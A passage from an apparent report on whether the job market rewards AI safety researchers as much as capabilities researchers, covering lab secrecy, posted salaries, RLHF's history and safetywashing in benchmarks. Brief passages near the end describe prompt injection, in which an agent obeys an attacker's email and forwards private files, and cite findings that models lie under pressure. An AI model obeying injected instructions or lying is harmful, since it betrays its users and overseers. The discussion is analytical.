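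Two of the companies escaped the trap. Relative to the value of its plants, Du Pont had been spending 10–30% more on maintenance than the industry's leaders, while its plants ran 10–15% less of the time. Its staff built a simulation game that let players experience years of neglect or maintenance within hours. At plants that adopted the program by the end of 1993, the average time between pump failures rose by 12% with every doubling of operating experience, and maintenance costs fell by 20%. At 23 comparable plants without the program, the time between failures rose by only 5% per doubling, and maintenance costs rose by 7%.

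BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, used the same game. Its maintenance costs rose 30% in the first six months, but pump failures eventually fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998. One team stopped the refinery from burning off butane, which saved $1.5 million a year. The work took two weeks and cost $5,000, and team members had known how to do it for eight years.

The comparison plants make the Du Pont result fairly convincing, though the plants that joined early may have had better managers. The evidence on who gets credit is weaker because it consists mostly of interviews, and it concerns recognition inside a company. An outside employer knows less than the current one about what a person prevented, so prevention probably earns even less credit in the job market.

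The two successes suggest that prevention can earn credit when failures are frequent enough to count. Pumps break often, so a refinery can compare how many broke before and after a change. AI labs can make similar comparisons for common failures, such as users getting around a model's safeguards, but not for the rare disasters that concern many safety researchers most.

Developers may write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough to use. But an outside employer can't easily tell a sound case from a merely plausible one, and can't yet rely on academic reviewers to do so. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) listed prominent research on safety cases for alignment and found that none of it had been formally peer reviewed, probably because the field moves so quickly.

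### The case that safety researchers are easier to see

At a frontier lab, safety results may be clearer to outsiders than capabilities results, contrary to what the two-task example assumes. A company has strong reasons to hide what makes its models better and fewer reasons to hide how it makes them safe. A capabilities researcher might leave after three years with her most important work still secret, while a colleague in alignment leaves with half a dozen papers that any employer can read. If the noise variances in the example were swapped, safety effort would earn 0.60 and capabilities effort 0.09.

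Technology companies used to attract academics partly by promising that they could keep publishing. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reported that leading AI firms began asking employees to keep their achievements secret after the release of ChatGPT. Google's experience shows why firms became more secretive. In 2017 its researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and competitors built their products on it. Google held patents on parts of the technology, but according to the AI ethicist Mohamed Abdalla, nobody paid Google for it.

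In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules for publishing research. The main changes, quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), were a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and a review in which researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. One current researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers now. According to joshuaberkowitz.us' *Shifting Tides*, DeepMind defended the new process by saying that it still published hundreds of papers a year and that the process saved researchers from wasting effort on work it would not release.

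Safety research makes up a sizable part of what AI companies publish. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, by authors at five companies and six American universities. They classified 1,178 of the papers as research on safety and reliability. When they divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, this research accounted for 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for their safety and reliability research than any of the universities had for theirs.

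The companies' papers on generative AI of all kinds were also widely cited:

| Institution | Papers | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 64 | 278 |
| Meta | 64 | 196 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 131 |
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 72 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 32 |
| Six universities combined | 3,578 | 22 |

These figures probably understate OpenAI's influence, because the data omit one of its best-known papers, on training models to follow instructions. That paper had about 13,000 citations, almost three-quarters of the 17,709 that Strauss and colleagues recorded for all of OpenAI's other work.

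This evidence suggests that a safety researcher at a leading lab can build a public record that would be strong even by university standards, but it does not show that she is more visible than her capabilities colleagues. Safety made up 16% of papers, so safety researchers published more per person than their colleagues only if they were less than 16% of the research staff, and Strauss and colleagues did not count staff. Their safety category is also broad, since it includes reliability, bias and privacy as well as alignment.

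The companies' safety papers also leave out much of what safety staff do. Most deal with alignment or testing before release. Only four papers in the collection addressed moderation and filtering, the systems that block harmful requests and answers in a live product. Someone who keeps those filters working may therefore have almost nothing to show an outside employer, even if a colleague who designs alignment methods has an excellent portfolio.

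Labs filter their safety findings too. DeepMind held back work that made Google's models look weak, as well as research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Some years earlier, Google had added a review for papers on "sensitive topics". Dave and Dastin of Reuters found that a senior manager had told researchers who wrote a study on content recommendation to "take great care to strike a positive tone".

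Outside testers face similar pressure. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) revealed in October that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what independent evaluators may publish about their models, for fear of exposing trade secrets. If a lab blocks publication of an embarrassing result, the people who found it lose credit for what may be their most useful work. Employers also have less reason to trust the favorable results that are published, since they can't tell what the lab left out.

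Secrecy does not hide capabilities researchers completely either. A rival can try the finished model, ask former colleagues who was responsible for it, and interview a candidate about technical problems without asking for her old lab's methods. Still, secrecy about capabilities work probably leaves alignment researchers who publish regularly at least as visible as most of their capabilities colleagues. It does little for people whose safety work consists of internal testing, safeguards or persuading a team to delay a release.

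### Who did the work?

Even when employers can see a result, they may not know whom to credit for it. A report on a frontier model can list hundreds of authors, sometimes in alphabetical order. Strauss and colleagues split the credit for each paper equally among its authors, so if two of four authors worked at OpenAI, the company got half. This is sensible for comparing institutions, but an employer who did the same would rate the person who had the main idea no higher than one who ran a minor experiment.

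In the two-task example, suppose ten people contribute to a result and employers see only the total. If one of them makes an extra unit of effort, employers raise their opinion of all ten equally. Her own reward falls from 0.60 to about 0.09 in capabilities work, and from 0.09 to about 0.05 in safety work. Teamwork therefore weakens the incentive for capabilities work more than the incentive for safety work, reducing the ratio between them from 6.7 to 1.8.

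If safety teams are smaller, the advantage can shift to safety work. With 50 people on a capabilities result and three on a safety result, an extra unit of effort earns about 0.02 in capabilities work and 0.075 in safety work. This may be the best argument that a safety record can be clearer than a capabilities record, because it holds even if safety results are much noisier. But it assumes that employers know nothing about the 50 people beyond their names. In practice, the leaders of a large project are often well known, and most of the uncertainty is about everyone else.

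Few people at AI startups have led many papers. In July 2026 the Stanford researcher John Ioannidis and his colleagues posted a study of all 317 private AI companies that had been worth more than $1 billion at some point between 1998 and 2025. They counted only papers whose first or corresponding author worked at the company, and more than half of the companies had none. OpenAI received almost 40% of all the citations, yet only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had five or more such papers, according to a Chinese news report, *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026). The count understates what outsiders can read because it excludes blog posts and technical reports, where AI companies now publish much of their work. But those formats often have long author lists or name only the company.

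Kaarbøe and Olsen compared giving each person sole responsibility for one of two tasks with having people share responsibility for both. Sharing weakened individual career incentives. This was harmful in some cases but useful in others, where people would otherwise have worked too hard to impress the market. They also cite a study by Auriol, Friebel and Pechlivanos, which found that career concerns discourage people from helping their teammates. This is a particular worry for safety, since much of it involves checking other people's work.

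A list of who did what could restore some of the lost credit. Dewatripont and colleagues found that incentives grow stronger when employers learn more about how luck or other outside influences affected a result. Such a list does this by separating a researcher's part from her colleagues'. It would help safety staff most if it also included work that led to no publishable finding, such as a test that the model passed.

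How work is divided into jobs also matters. In *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (1999), Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole found that government officials have weaker incentives when their agency pursues several missions, and weaker still when outsiders are unsure which missions it is pursuing. Specialization strengthened their incentives. By the same reasoning, a researcher on a dedicated safety team has more to gain from doing safety work well than one who spends a third of her time on it inside a product team, where an outsider reading her résumé may not realize that she did any.

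## What does the market pay for each kind of record?

A visible record raises a researcher's pay only if employers want more of the work it shows. For capabilities work, the best-known evidence comes from 2025, when Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, tried to catch up with other AI companies by hiring away their leading researchers. Most of the pay figures come from press reports, and Meta disputes the largest.

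### The largest offers

The biggest reported offer went to Andrew Tulloch, who had worked at Meta for 11 years, left for OpenAI in 2023 and then cofounded Thinking Machines Lab. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, Meta offered him a package that could have been worth $1.5 billion over at least six years, but only with top bonuses and extraordinary stock performance. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and Meta called the figure "ridiculous", according to The Decoder's *Mark Zuckerberg still seeks AI talent as Meta hires Andrew Tulloch*. Tulloch refused the offer, then joined Meta a few months later for an undisclosed amount, according to 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026). What Meta eventually paid him could be far less than $1.5 billion.

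Meta also reportedly offered $250 million over four years to a researcher who had cofounded a startup that trained AI agents to use computers. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future*, cited this offer as an example of technology companies' lavish spending on a few people. They added that companies have spent billions on "reverse-acquihires", in which a company hires a startup's star staff without buying the startup.

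The most disputed figure is a signing bonus of up to $100 million. Huxiu's *AI人才天价薪酬背后* (2026) recounted that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed that Meta was making offers to researchers. Ben Mann, a cofounder of Anthropic, said the offers were real and quite cheap compared with the value that companies create. But Meta's spokesman Andy Stone denied that anyone had received a signing bonus that large and said the number combined several kinds of pay. It seems safe to conclude that Meta offered some researchers very large sums, but not that it paid anyone $100 million on arrival.

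The claims from late 2026 are no firmer. On a podcast in November, the investor Jason Calacanis said that a new computer science graduate had been offered $40 million in shares over four years. 新智元's *Anthropic开出2.7亿天价疯抢CS本科生！OpenAI迎史上最惨一周* (2026) named Anthropic as the bidder in its headline. If the story is true, employers will sometimes pay that much for promise alone, since a new graduate has hardly any record. In China, pay for elite AI specialists has reached 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million) a year, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026).

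Tulloch and the startup founder were both known for building AI systems, and none of these reports mentions a recipient known mainly for safety work. The market for capabilities researchers also extends well beyond a few celebrities. Sanders and Schneier cite a model of who leaves universities for industry, fitted to data from nearly seven million papers. In that model, researchers about five years into their careers whose work was among the most cited were 100 times as likely to leave in the following year as those ten years in with average citations. The two groups differ in both career stage and citations, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from their citation records.

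### Why a slightly better researcher might earn far more

The economist Sherwin Rosen showed that small differences in ability can produce large differences in pay, so someone who earns 30 times as much as a colleague need not be about 30 times as good. This superstar effect occurs when one person's work reaches a huge market and several less able people can't replace the best one. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) illustrated it with pop music. Taylor Swift earned an estimated $60–70 million from Spotify in 2025 and several other very famous singers $5–25 million, though few people would call her several times better than they are. A recording can reach everyone at once, and listeners who want her songs won't accept two by somebody else instead.

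The same logic is easy to put into numbers. Suppose that a lab has *N* users and would earn *d* dollars more per user each year if it hired researcher A instead of researcher B. It could then afford to pay A up to

N × d

more than B each year. If *d* is ten cents, a lab with 10 million users could pay A up to $1 million extra, and a lab with a billion users up to $100 million. But if two people like B could together do everything A does, no lab would pay A more than twice B's salary.

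Epoch AI argued that AI research meets both conditions. ChatGPT has almost a billion users, served by a handful of models, so one researcher's improvement can reach all of those users. Labs also have too little computing power to test every idea, so they need people who can tell which experiments are worth running. Suppose a lab can run ten large experiments at once, and a superstar learns something useful from three of them while a very good researcher does so from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help if they all learn from the same two.

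That last assumption matters a good deal because, if the second researcher would learn from a different pair of experiments, two very good people would learn more than one superstar. Epoch AI acknowledged in a note that researchers notice different things, and that an additional superstar would be worth less if there were already many. It also knew of no good way to measure researchers' ability, so nobody has tested the theory directly on AI labs.

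Epoch AI put typical pay at about $50,000 a year for postdocs, roughly $1 million for most researchers at frontier labs, and more than $30 million for superstars. The superstar estimate comes from news reports, so it is as uncertain as they are.

Epoch AI also gave other reasons why top pay might be so high:

- Labs may see themselves as racing for a prize worth trillions of dollars a year, in which case even a slightly better chance of winning would justify a huge salary. This could push pay above the researcher's value to society.
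- A researcher who changes jobs takes trade secrets with her, including the results of experiments that a rival would have to spend a fortune to repeat.
- Many top researchers manage teams, so part of their pay is for management.
- Labs may simply misjudge how much a researcher's quality matters.

Huxiu's article stressed the employer's finances. Training a frontier model can cost over $100 million, so a person who prevents one failed run may save the company more than her salary. The company also considers how much it would lose if a rival hired her. On this view, companies pay a premium to researchers who can fix whatever is currently holding them back, and a researcher can lose that premium if the bottleneck changes, even if she is as able as before.

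Sanders and Schneier thought companies were making a mistake, because science is a team activity. They cited research showing that papers by larger collaborations have more impact. That is a reasonable argument for building strong institutions, but it doesn't refute the superstar effect, because a superstar can work as part of a team. A team of 200 might get a lot more done if the person choosing its experiments were slightly better.

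Parts of the argument apply equally to safety. A better safeguard reaches every user as fast as a better answer does, and choosing which dangers to test for takes judgment that a lab can't replace with more staff. The important difference is in *d*, the amount the lab earns, which may include little of a safeguard's value to the public.

Trade secrets also favor capabilities researchers. Rivals can use an alignment researcher's published methods without hiring her, but hiring a capabilities researcher is one of the few ways to learn what she knows. The capabilities researcher may therefore command higher pay, even if secrecy makes her ability harder for employers to judge.

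### Posted salaries

For less famous researchers, job listings are a better guide than news reports. In 2026 the press covered an OpenAI safety job, with articles including IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems*. The person hired for the job, listed as *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety*, would prepare for AI systems that increasingly do the work of building their successors, and would design ways to monitor such systems and keep them under human control. The salary range was $295,000–$445,000 in June, but OpenAI had raised it to $380,000–$500,000 by October.

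OpenAI was also hiring people to bring about the development that this researcher would guard against. Its *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI* works on the team that automates the company's own research. In August the job paid $295,000–$445,000, the same as the safety job before its raise.

Other listings allow a broader comparison. In safety, OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment* involves experiments on whether models follow human intent, and another OpenAI job involves training and testing agents for safety. In capabilities, OpenAI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, RL/Reasoning* and *Researcher, Synthetic RL* both concern reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Post-Training* covers refining a model after its main training, and another listing is for product research on a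 "personal AGI".

| OpenAI job | Kind of work | Posted salary | Month in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement safety | Safety | $380,000–$500,000 | October |
| Agent safety | Safety | $380,000–$500,000 | September |
| Alignment | Safety | $295,000–$500,000 | November |
| Self-improvement | Capabilities | $295,000–$445,000 | August |
| Reasoning | Capabilities | $295,000–$445,000 | November |
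| Synthetic reinforcement learning | Capabilities | $295,000–$445,000 | October |
| Post-training | Capabilities | $295,000–$555,000 | June |
| Personal AGI | Capabilities | $380,000–$500,000 | June |

The midpoints of these ranges average about $426,000 for the safety jobs and $395,000 for the capabilities jobs. Eight listings are too few to show that OpenAI pays more for safety, especially since their dates differ, but they don't suggest that it pays less.

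Anthropic's listings look different. Its *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* job had a top salary of $500,000 in March, and the range had not changed by the end of June. Around the same time, the top salary was $850,000 for both *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, Pre-training*, a job on the main training of Anthropic's models, and *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, a job working out how models arrive at their answers. Interpretability counts as safety work here because Anthropic describes its purpose as making advanced systems safe.

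The company had raised all three ranges since January, when the alignment job paid at most $340,000, the pre-training job $425,000 and the interpretability job $560,000. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Universes* job, which involves building realistic environments for training agents, already paid up to $850,000 that month.

| Anthropic job | Kind of work | January 2026 | March to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
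| Alignment | Safety | $315,000–$340,000 | $350,000–$500,000 |
| Interpretability | Safety | $315,000–$560,000 | $350,000–$850,000 |
| Pre-training | Capabilities | $340,000–$425,000 | $350,000–$850,000 |
| Agent training | Capabilities | $500,000–$850,000 | |

Anthropic, the lab best known for its safety mission, has a lower salary ceiling for alignment than for pre-training. The gap arises because Anthropic offers higher salaries than OpenAI for capabilities work and for interpretability, but has the same ceiling as OpenAI for alignment.

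Seniority could also explain some of the gap. The alignment listing calls for "some experience" of empirical AI research, while the pre-training listing calls for an advanced degree and the agent-training listing for good research taste or senior technical experience. A lab has to post a wide pay range to hire both beginners and veterans through one listing. The comparison with interpretability suggests that pay at Anthropic does not divide neatly into high for capabilities and low for safety.

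### Shares, and employers that have none

The posted salary ranges leave out equity (shares in the company), which both labs also offer. OpenAI's staff sold $7 billion of their shares in August 2026, according to the job site Simplify, after selling $6.6 billion the previous October. The August sale averages about $1.6 million per employee using a count of roughly 4,500 staff published in July, or about $0.9 million using the 8,000 that OpenAI planned to have by the end of the year. Long-serving staff presumably sold far more than recent hires, but both averages exceed the highest salary in the OpenAI listings.

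The midpoint of the listed pay range for OpenAI's self-improvement safety job is $70,000 higher than for its capabilities counterpart. But the listings don't include the number of shares that come with each job, and a modest difference in shares could easily reverse the gap.

Equity also widens the gap between labs and the other employers of safety researchers. Government institutes and nonprofits have no shares to give, so even at the same salary, their researchers would be much worse off than a lab's if the lab's value kept rising. Universities typically pay lower salaries as well. Anthropic's safety fellowship pays $3,850 a week, according to IBTimes UK, which would come to about $200,000 over a full year, around four times Epoch AI's estimate for a postdoc. Early-career researchers can therefore earn much more from safety work at a lab than from academic research of any kind, though a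 fellowship offers less security than a permanent job.

These differences give safety researchers a reason to care what labs think of them, even if they would rather work elsewhere. A government evaluator who hopes to join a lab later may hesitate to publish a test that embarrasses it, or she may conclude that a reputation for finding serious flaws is her best qualification. Salary figures can't show whether labs reward researchers for withholding such results or for publishing them.

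### Jobs and companies built on a safety record

A safety record can lead to a job at a frontier lab even without a record of building models. Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he led a team that investigated how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. His own reports covered AI systems that seek power or deceive their developers. In November 2025 he announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) that he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models. His case illustrates how public writing can build a safety record, since anyone at Anthropic could have read his work before hiring him.

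Labs also hire experienced safety staff from one another. Anthropic has recruited alignment researchers from OpenAI, including Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's alignment work and moved in 2024 after publicly criticizing the company. Such moves show that rivals value this experience, but they show little about how much rivals pay for it.

Anthropic's founders may have received the largest financial reward for a safety reputation. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and started the company in 2021, presenting it as a lab devoted to safety. It raised $30 billion in February 2026 and another $65 billion in May, according to the job site Welcome to the Jungle. IBTimes UK put its value at up to $950 billion.

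It is hard to say how much of this money investors paid for safety, because the founders had strong records in both safety and capabilities. Amodei had led a safety team at OpenAI and been the company's vice president of research. In its job listings, Anthropic describes its research as continuing its team's earlier projects. These include "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", an influential paper on how AI systems can go wrong, but also GPT-3, the large language model OpenAI released in 2020, and research on how models improve with size.

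Anthropic's earliest funding is more informative than its latest, since by 2026 investors were buying into an established business. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype cofounder and prominent donor to AI risk research, led the company's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. At least one early backer therefore seems to have cared about safety for its own sake. The tens of billions that followed came from a much broader group, most of whom probably expected to make money.

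Safe Superintelligence raises the same question, but has no successful product to complicate it. Ilya Sutskever cofounded the company in 2024 with the stated aim of building only a safe superintelligent AI, and investors valued it at $32 billion in 2025. He had helped lead alignment research at OpenAI, but he had also been its chief scientist and had worked on the 2012 image-recognition system that set off the modern AI boom.

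Investors have also put large sums into founders known mainly for capabilities, such as David Silver and Mira Murati, so a safety reputation is not necessary for raising billions. Testing whether it is sufficient would require a founder who had raised a similar sum with a strong safety record and no record of building powerful systems. Neither Amodei nor Sutskever fits that description.

A safety reputation might still have increased the amount these founders could raise. It can help a company recruit people who would not work for a less careful lab, and it may reassure customers. IBTimes UK similarly suggested that when OpenAI sold shares to the public, investors would look at how well it managed risk. If so, investors would pay for a safety record because they expect it to be profitable, and they would pay less if it stopped being so.

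### What pay leaves out

Suppose a lab pays one researcher $370,000 for capabilities work and an equally able one $300,000 for safety work. The lab might value safety work less, or the safety researcher might accept less money because she likes the work. Economists use the term "compensating differential" for a pay difference that offsets how much people like or dislike a job.

The best-known study of this among researchers concerns biologists. Scott Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, wanted to know whether they accept lower pay in return for freedom to take part in science, for example by publishing. Comparing the salaries of different scientists can hide the answer, because the ablest ones may get both more money and more freedom. An invented example illustrates the problem:

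| | Offer that allows publishing | Offer that forbids it |
|---|---|---|
| Abler scientist | $100,000 | $125,000 |
| Less able scientist | $80,000 | $100,000 |

Each scientist would have to give up 20% of the higher offer to be free to publish. But if the abler scientist accepts the job that allows publishing and the less able one accepts the job that forbids it, both earn $100,000, and comparing their salaries would not reveal the pay cut.

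Stern avoided this problem by surveying young biologists about all their job offers, including those they turned down, and comparing the offers each person received. Offers with more scientific freedom tended to pay less. This pattern depended on comparing offers made to the same person, as the example suggests. Sanders and Schneier put the pay discount for jobs that allow publishing at roughly 20%.

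Some of the biologists may have accepted lower pay because they expected a stronger publication record to bring better offers later. The discount would then partly reflect career concerns, and not only the value they place on publishing for its own sake.

Both motives could lower the pay of safety researchers, who often care about the purpose of their work and can publish more of it than many capabilities researchers. The pay range for OpenAI's self-improvement job has a midpoint of $370,000, and a 20% discount would bring that to $296,000. OpenAI's matching safety job starts at $380,000, so the company does not seem to rely on such a discount. It may need people who have equally good offers for capabilities work and no strong preference between the two.

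Some people may demand extra pay to do safety work at a frontier lab because they think the lab itself is dangerous. Carlsmith discussed whether people concerned about AI safety should work at such companies in part of his announcement. A researcher with these doubts might want more money from OpenAI than from a nonprofit for running the same tests.

A comparison like Stern's would require AI researchers who had offers for both safety and capabilities work at the same lab. Without it, it is also hard to rule out that differences in skill explain differences in pay. If applicants for pre-training jobs have more experience with very large computer systems, they would earn more even if labs valued both kinds of work equally. Safety jobs that require an unusual combination of engineering and strategic judgment, such as the one at OpenAI, could likewise pay more because of the skills they require.

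Pay also depends on supply. A lab might consider its tenth alignment researcher extremely valuable and still hire her cheaply because dozens of others want the job. If a training program then doubled the number of qualified applicants, pay might fall even though the lab cared about safety as much as before. High pay shows that a skill is scarce relative to demand, but not that employers think it important.

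A career concern depends on how much a better record adds to later pay, which average pay does not measure. If every alignment researcher earned $500,000 regardless of her results, the job would be attractive but would give her no financial reason to do it well. The width of a salary range is a rough indication of how much a better record adds. At Anthropic, the top of the alignment range is 43% above the bottom, compared with 143% for pre-training and interpretability. At OpenAI, the figures are 69% for alignment and 51% for the reasoning job. The reward for an excellent record therefore seems larger for pre-training than for alignment at Anthropic, and slightly larger for alignment than for reasoning at OpenAI, though seniority probably accounts for much of the spread.

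### A typical researcher and one near the top

For a researcher with ordinary prospects at a frontier lab, posted salaries give no consistent reason to prefer capabilities work. On the available figures, safety work at OpenAI pays at least as well as capabilities work, while at Anthropic the comparison depends on the kind of safety work. Equity could change this if it differed systematically between safety and capabilities staff at the same level, but there is no public evidence that it does.

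The position is different for someone who might become a star. Suppose she expects to earn $70,000 a year more in safety, the difference between the midpoints for OpenAI's two self-improvement jobs. Over ten years, that adds up to $700,000. A 0.7% chance, or about one in 140, of a $100 million package available only in a capabilities career would be worth the same on average. She would want better odds if she disliked risk.

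Most researchers' chances are probably well below one in 140. They could be higher for someone already leading important research at a frontier lab, and pay that rises this steeply at the top would then outweigh any likely difference in salary. The job market may therefore be close to neutral for most of a lab's research staff but favor capabilities for the few people with the most influence over its research.

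## Can the same work build both records?

A researcher who wants the rewards of a capabilities career without giving up safety work might look for projects that count as both. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. Safety researchers developed it for language models, and it then became standard in making commercial chatbots.

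### From a safety problem to a product

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a formula for the reward. This works well for a game with a score, but a formula for cleaning a table is much harder to write, and a system given a crude one may earn a high reward without doing what anyone wanted. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) connected this difficulty to the concern that AI systems might pursue objectives that conflict with human values. They had the system learn the reward from people's judgments instead.

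A person watches two clips of the system's behavior, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give higher total rewards to the clips that people prefer. If it gives the two clips totals of R₁ and R₂, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the predicted rewards for two clips total 2 and 1, the predicted probability that a person will pick the first is 73%. If the person picks the second, training adjusts the totals to make that choice more likely. Meanwhile, the original system learns to maximize the predicted reward, and people judge clips of its new behavior. With about an hour of human feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip.

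OpenAI's alignment team later applied the method to GPT-3 to make InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's answers. The team trained GPT-3 on the examples, trained a reward model on the rankings, and then used reinforcement learning to raise the predicted reward.

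InstructGPT was better on both counts. When a task required sticking to a given text, its answers included made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. People also preferred a small InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), to the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. Reinforcement learning for the largest version took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for OpenAI's customers, spending more on alignment was a better value than training a larger model.

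In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for developers who used its models. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described this as the first use of the company's alignment research in its product. ChatGPT, which also used RLHF, came out that November and had an estimated 100 million monthly users by the following January. Other companies also trained their chatbots with RLHF.

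### Does the market pay for safety, or for the part that sells?

On an optimistic view, a market that rewards capabilities also rewards safety. Customers don't want a model that ignores instructions or invents facts, so a lab makes money by fixing these faults, and the people who fix them can show later employers both a safer model and a better product. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that labs might not adopt an alignment method that makes a model perform worse elsewhere, a loss they called an "alignment tax". RLHF made GPT-3 worse at some standard tests, but mixing in some of the original training data removed most of the loss. A researcher who wants labs to use her work therefore has a reason to look for safety methods with a low alignment tax.

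On a pessimistic reading, the market rewards only the safety work that helps sell products. Customers value a model that does what they ask, but InstructGPT usually did so even when this could hurt someone else. When told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

If a lab counts each dollar of harm to outsiders as ten cents, a safety project that earns $5 million and prevents $1 million of harm is worth $5.1 million to the lab. A safety project that earns nothing and prevents $20 million of harm is worth only $2 million to the lab, though it does far more good. The lab will promote the person behind the first project, and rivals with the same priorities will try to hire her.

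The security of AI agents is a more recent example. An agent that reads email may obey an attacker's message telling it to forward private files. Companies that use agents want protection against this attack, called prompt injection, because they would be the victims. They have less reason to pay for an agent that refuses when its own user orders something harmful, although labs may still worry about lawsuits and bad publicity.

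*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from 2024 and 2025 on resisting prompt injections and avoiding harmful tasks. GPT-4.1-nano was the best at resisting injections, scoring 0.94 out of 1, but it scored only 0.42 on avoiding harmful tasks. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.32 on injections and 0.89 on harmful tasks, though the second score may partly reflect incompetence, because the test counts a failed attempt at harm as safe. These results show that a model can be strong on the kind of safety its buyers need and weak on the kind that protects everyone else, but they can't show what the developers were trying to achieve.

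Some people concerned about AI safety think that RLHF did more harm than good, because it made AI more profitable and so sped up its development. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 study, disagreed in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that other methods worked nearly as well at the time and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway. In the comments, a critic guessed that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success. Christiano replied that $10 billion was plausible if total investment was $200–500 billion, as the critic believed. He guessed that holding back ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks.

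These are rough guesses, but the disagreement could affect a researcher's career. A lab will see her work on RLHF as an achievement in both safety and capabilities, but a philanthropic funder who agrees with the critic may count it against her.

### When a safety score measures capability

An employer who sees a good safety score may want to know whether safety work produced it. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) investigated how often a model could get a better safety score just by being more capable. The paper used "safetywashing" to mean presenting progress in capabilities as progress in safety.

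They started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capabilities benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They combined these into a single capabilities score for each model, weighting the benchmarks to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, which was about 71%. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on that score and their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other.

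| What a high safety score means | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizes everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Gives answers that people would prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Shows little stereotyping | CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 |
| Resists prompts written to defeat its safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
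| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capabilities benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68. By that standard, the first three safety benchmarks in the table barely differed from capabilities tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks had this problem.

The exact share depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. Ren and colleagues included a graduate-level science exam because researchers use it in experiments on supervising advanced AI, but few people would call a good exam result safe behavior. A property can also be important even if it correlates highly with capabilities. If more capable models believe fewer falsehoods, that is good news and fits the optimistic reading. But the correlation makes a high score weak evidence of the safety team's skill, since a larger model might have achieved it without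 them.

Comparing two versions of the same model avoids much of this problem. InstructGPT did better than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA at the same size, so size can't explain the improvement. But Ren and colleagues recommended against relying on such comparisons, because researchers tend to stop making them once a benchmark becomes popular. They preferred benchmarks designed to separate safety from capability.

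They also described how people can build a safety record without doing much for safety. Readers may assume that a paper is about safety because a famous safety researcher or a safety team wrote it. Researchers may also present capabilities work as safety work to win grants. Both are examples of career concerns, and they suggest that funders sometimes reward work for being labeled as safety.

Later studies mostly support the view that greater capability does not automatically make models safer. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tested whether models lie under pressure. Across 27 models, factual accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (correlation 0.87), but more capable models were not necessarily more honest. None of the leading models was honest in more than 46% of cases. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of 40 benchmarks, found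 preliminary evidence that more capable agents can be easier to attack or more likely to misbehave on their own.

Part of the explanation is that weak models can't do much harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example that people might judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 because only GPT-5 could help design a weapon.

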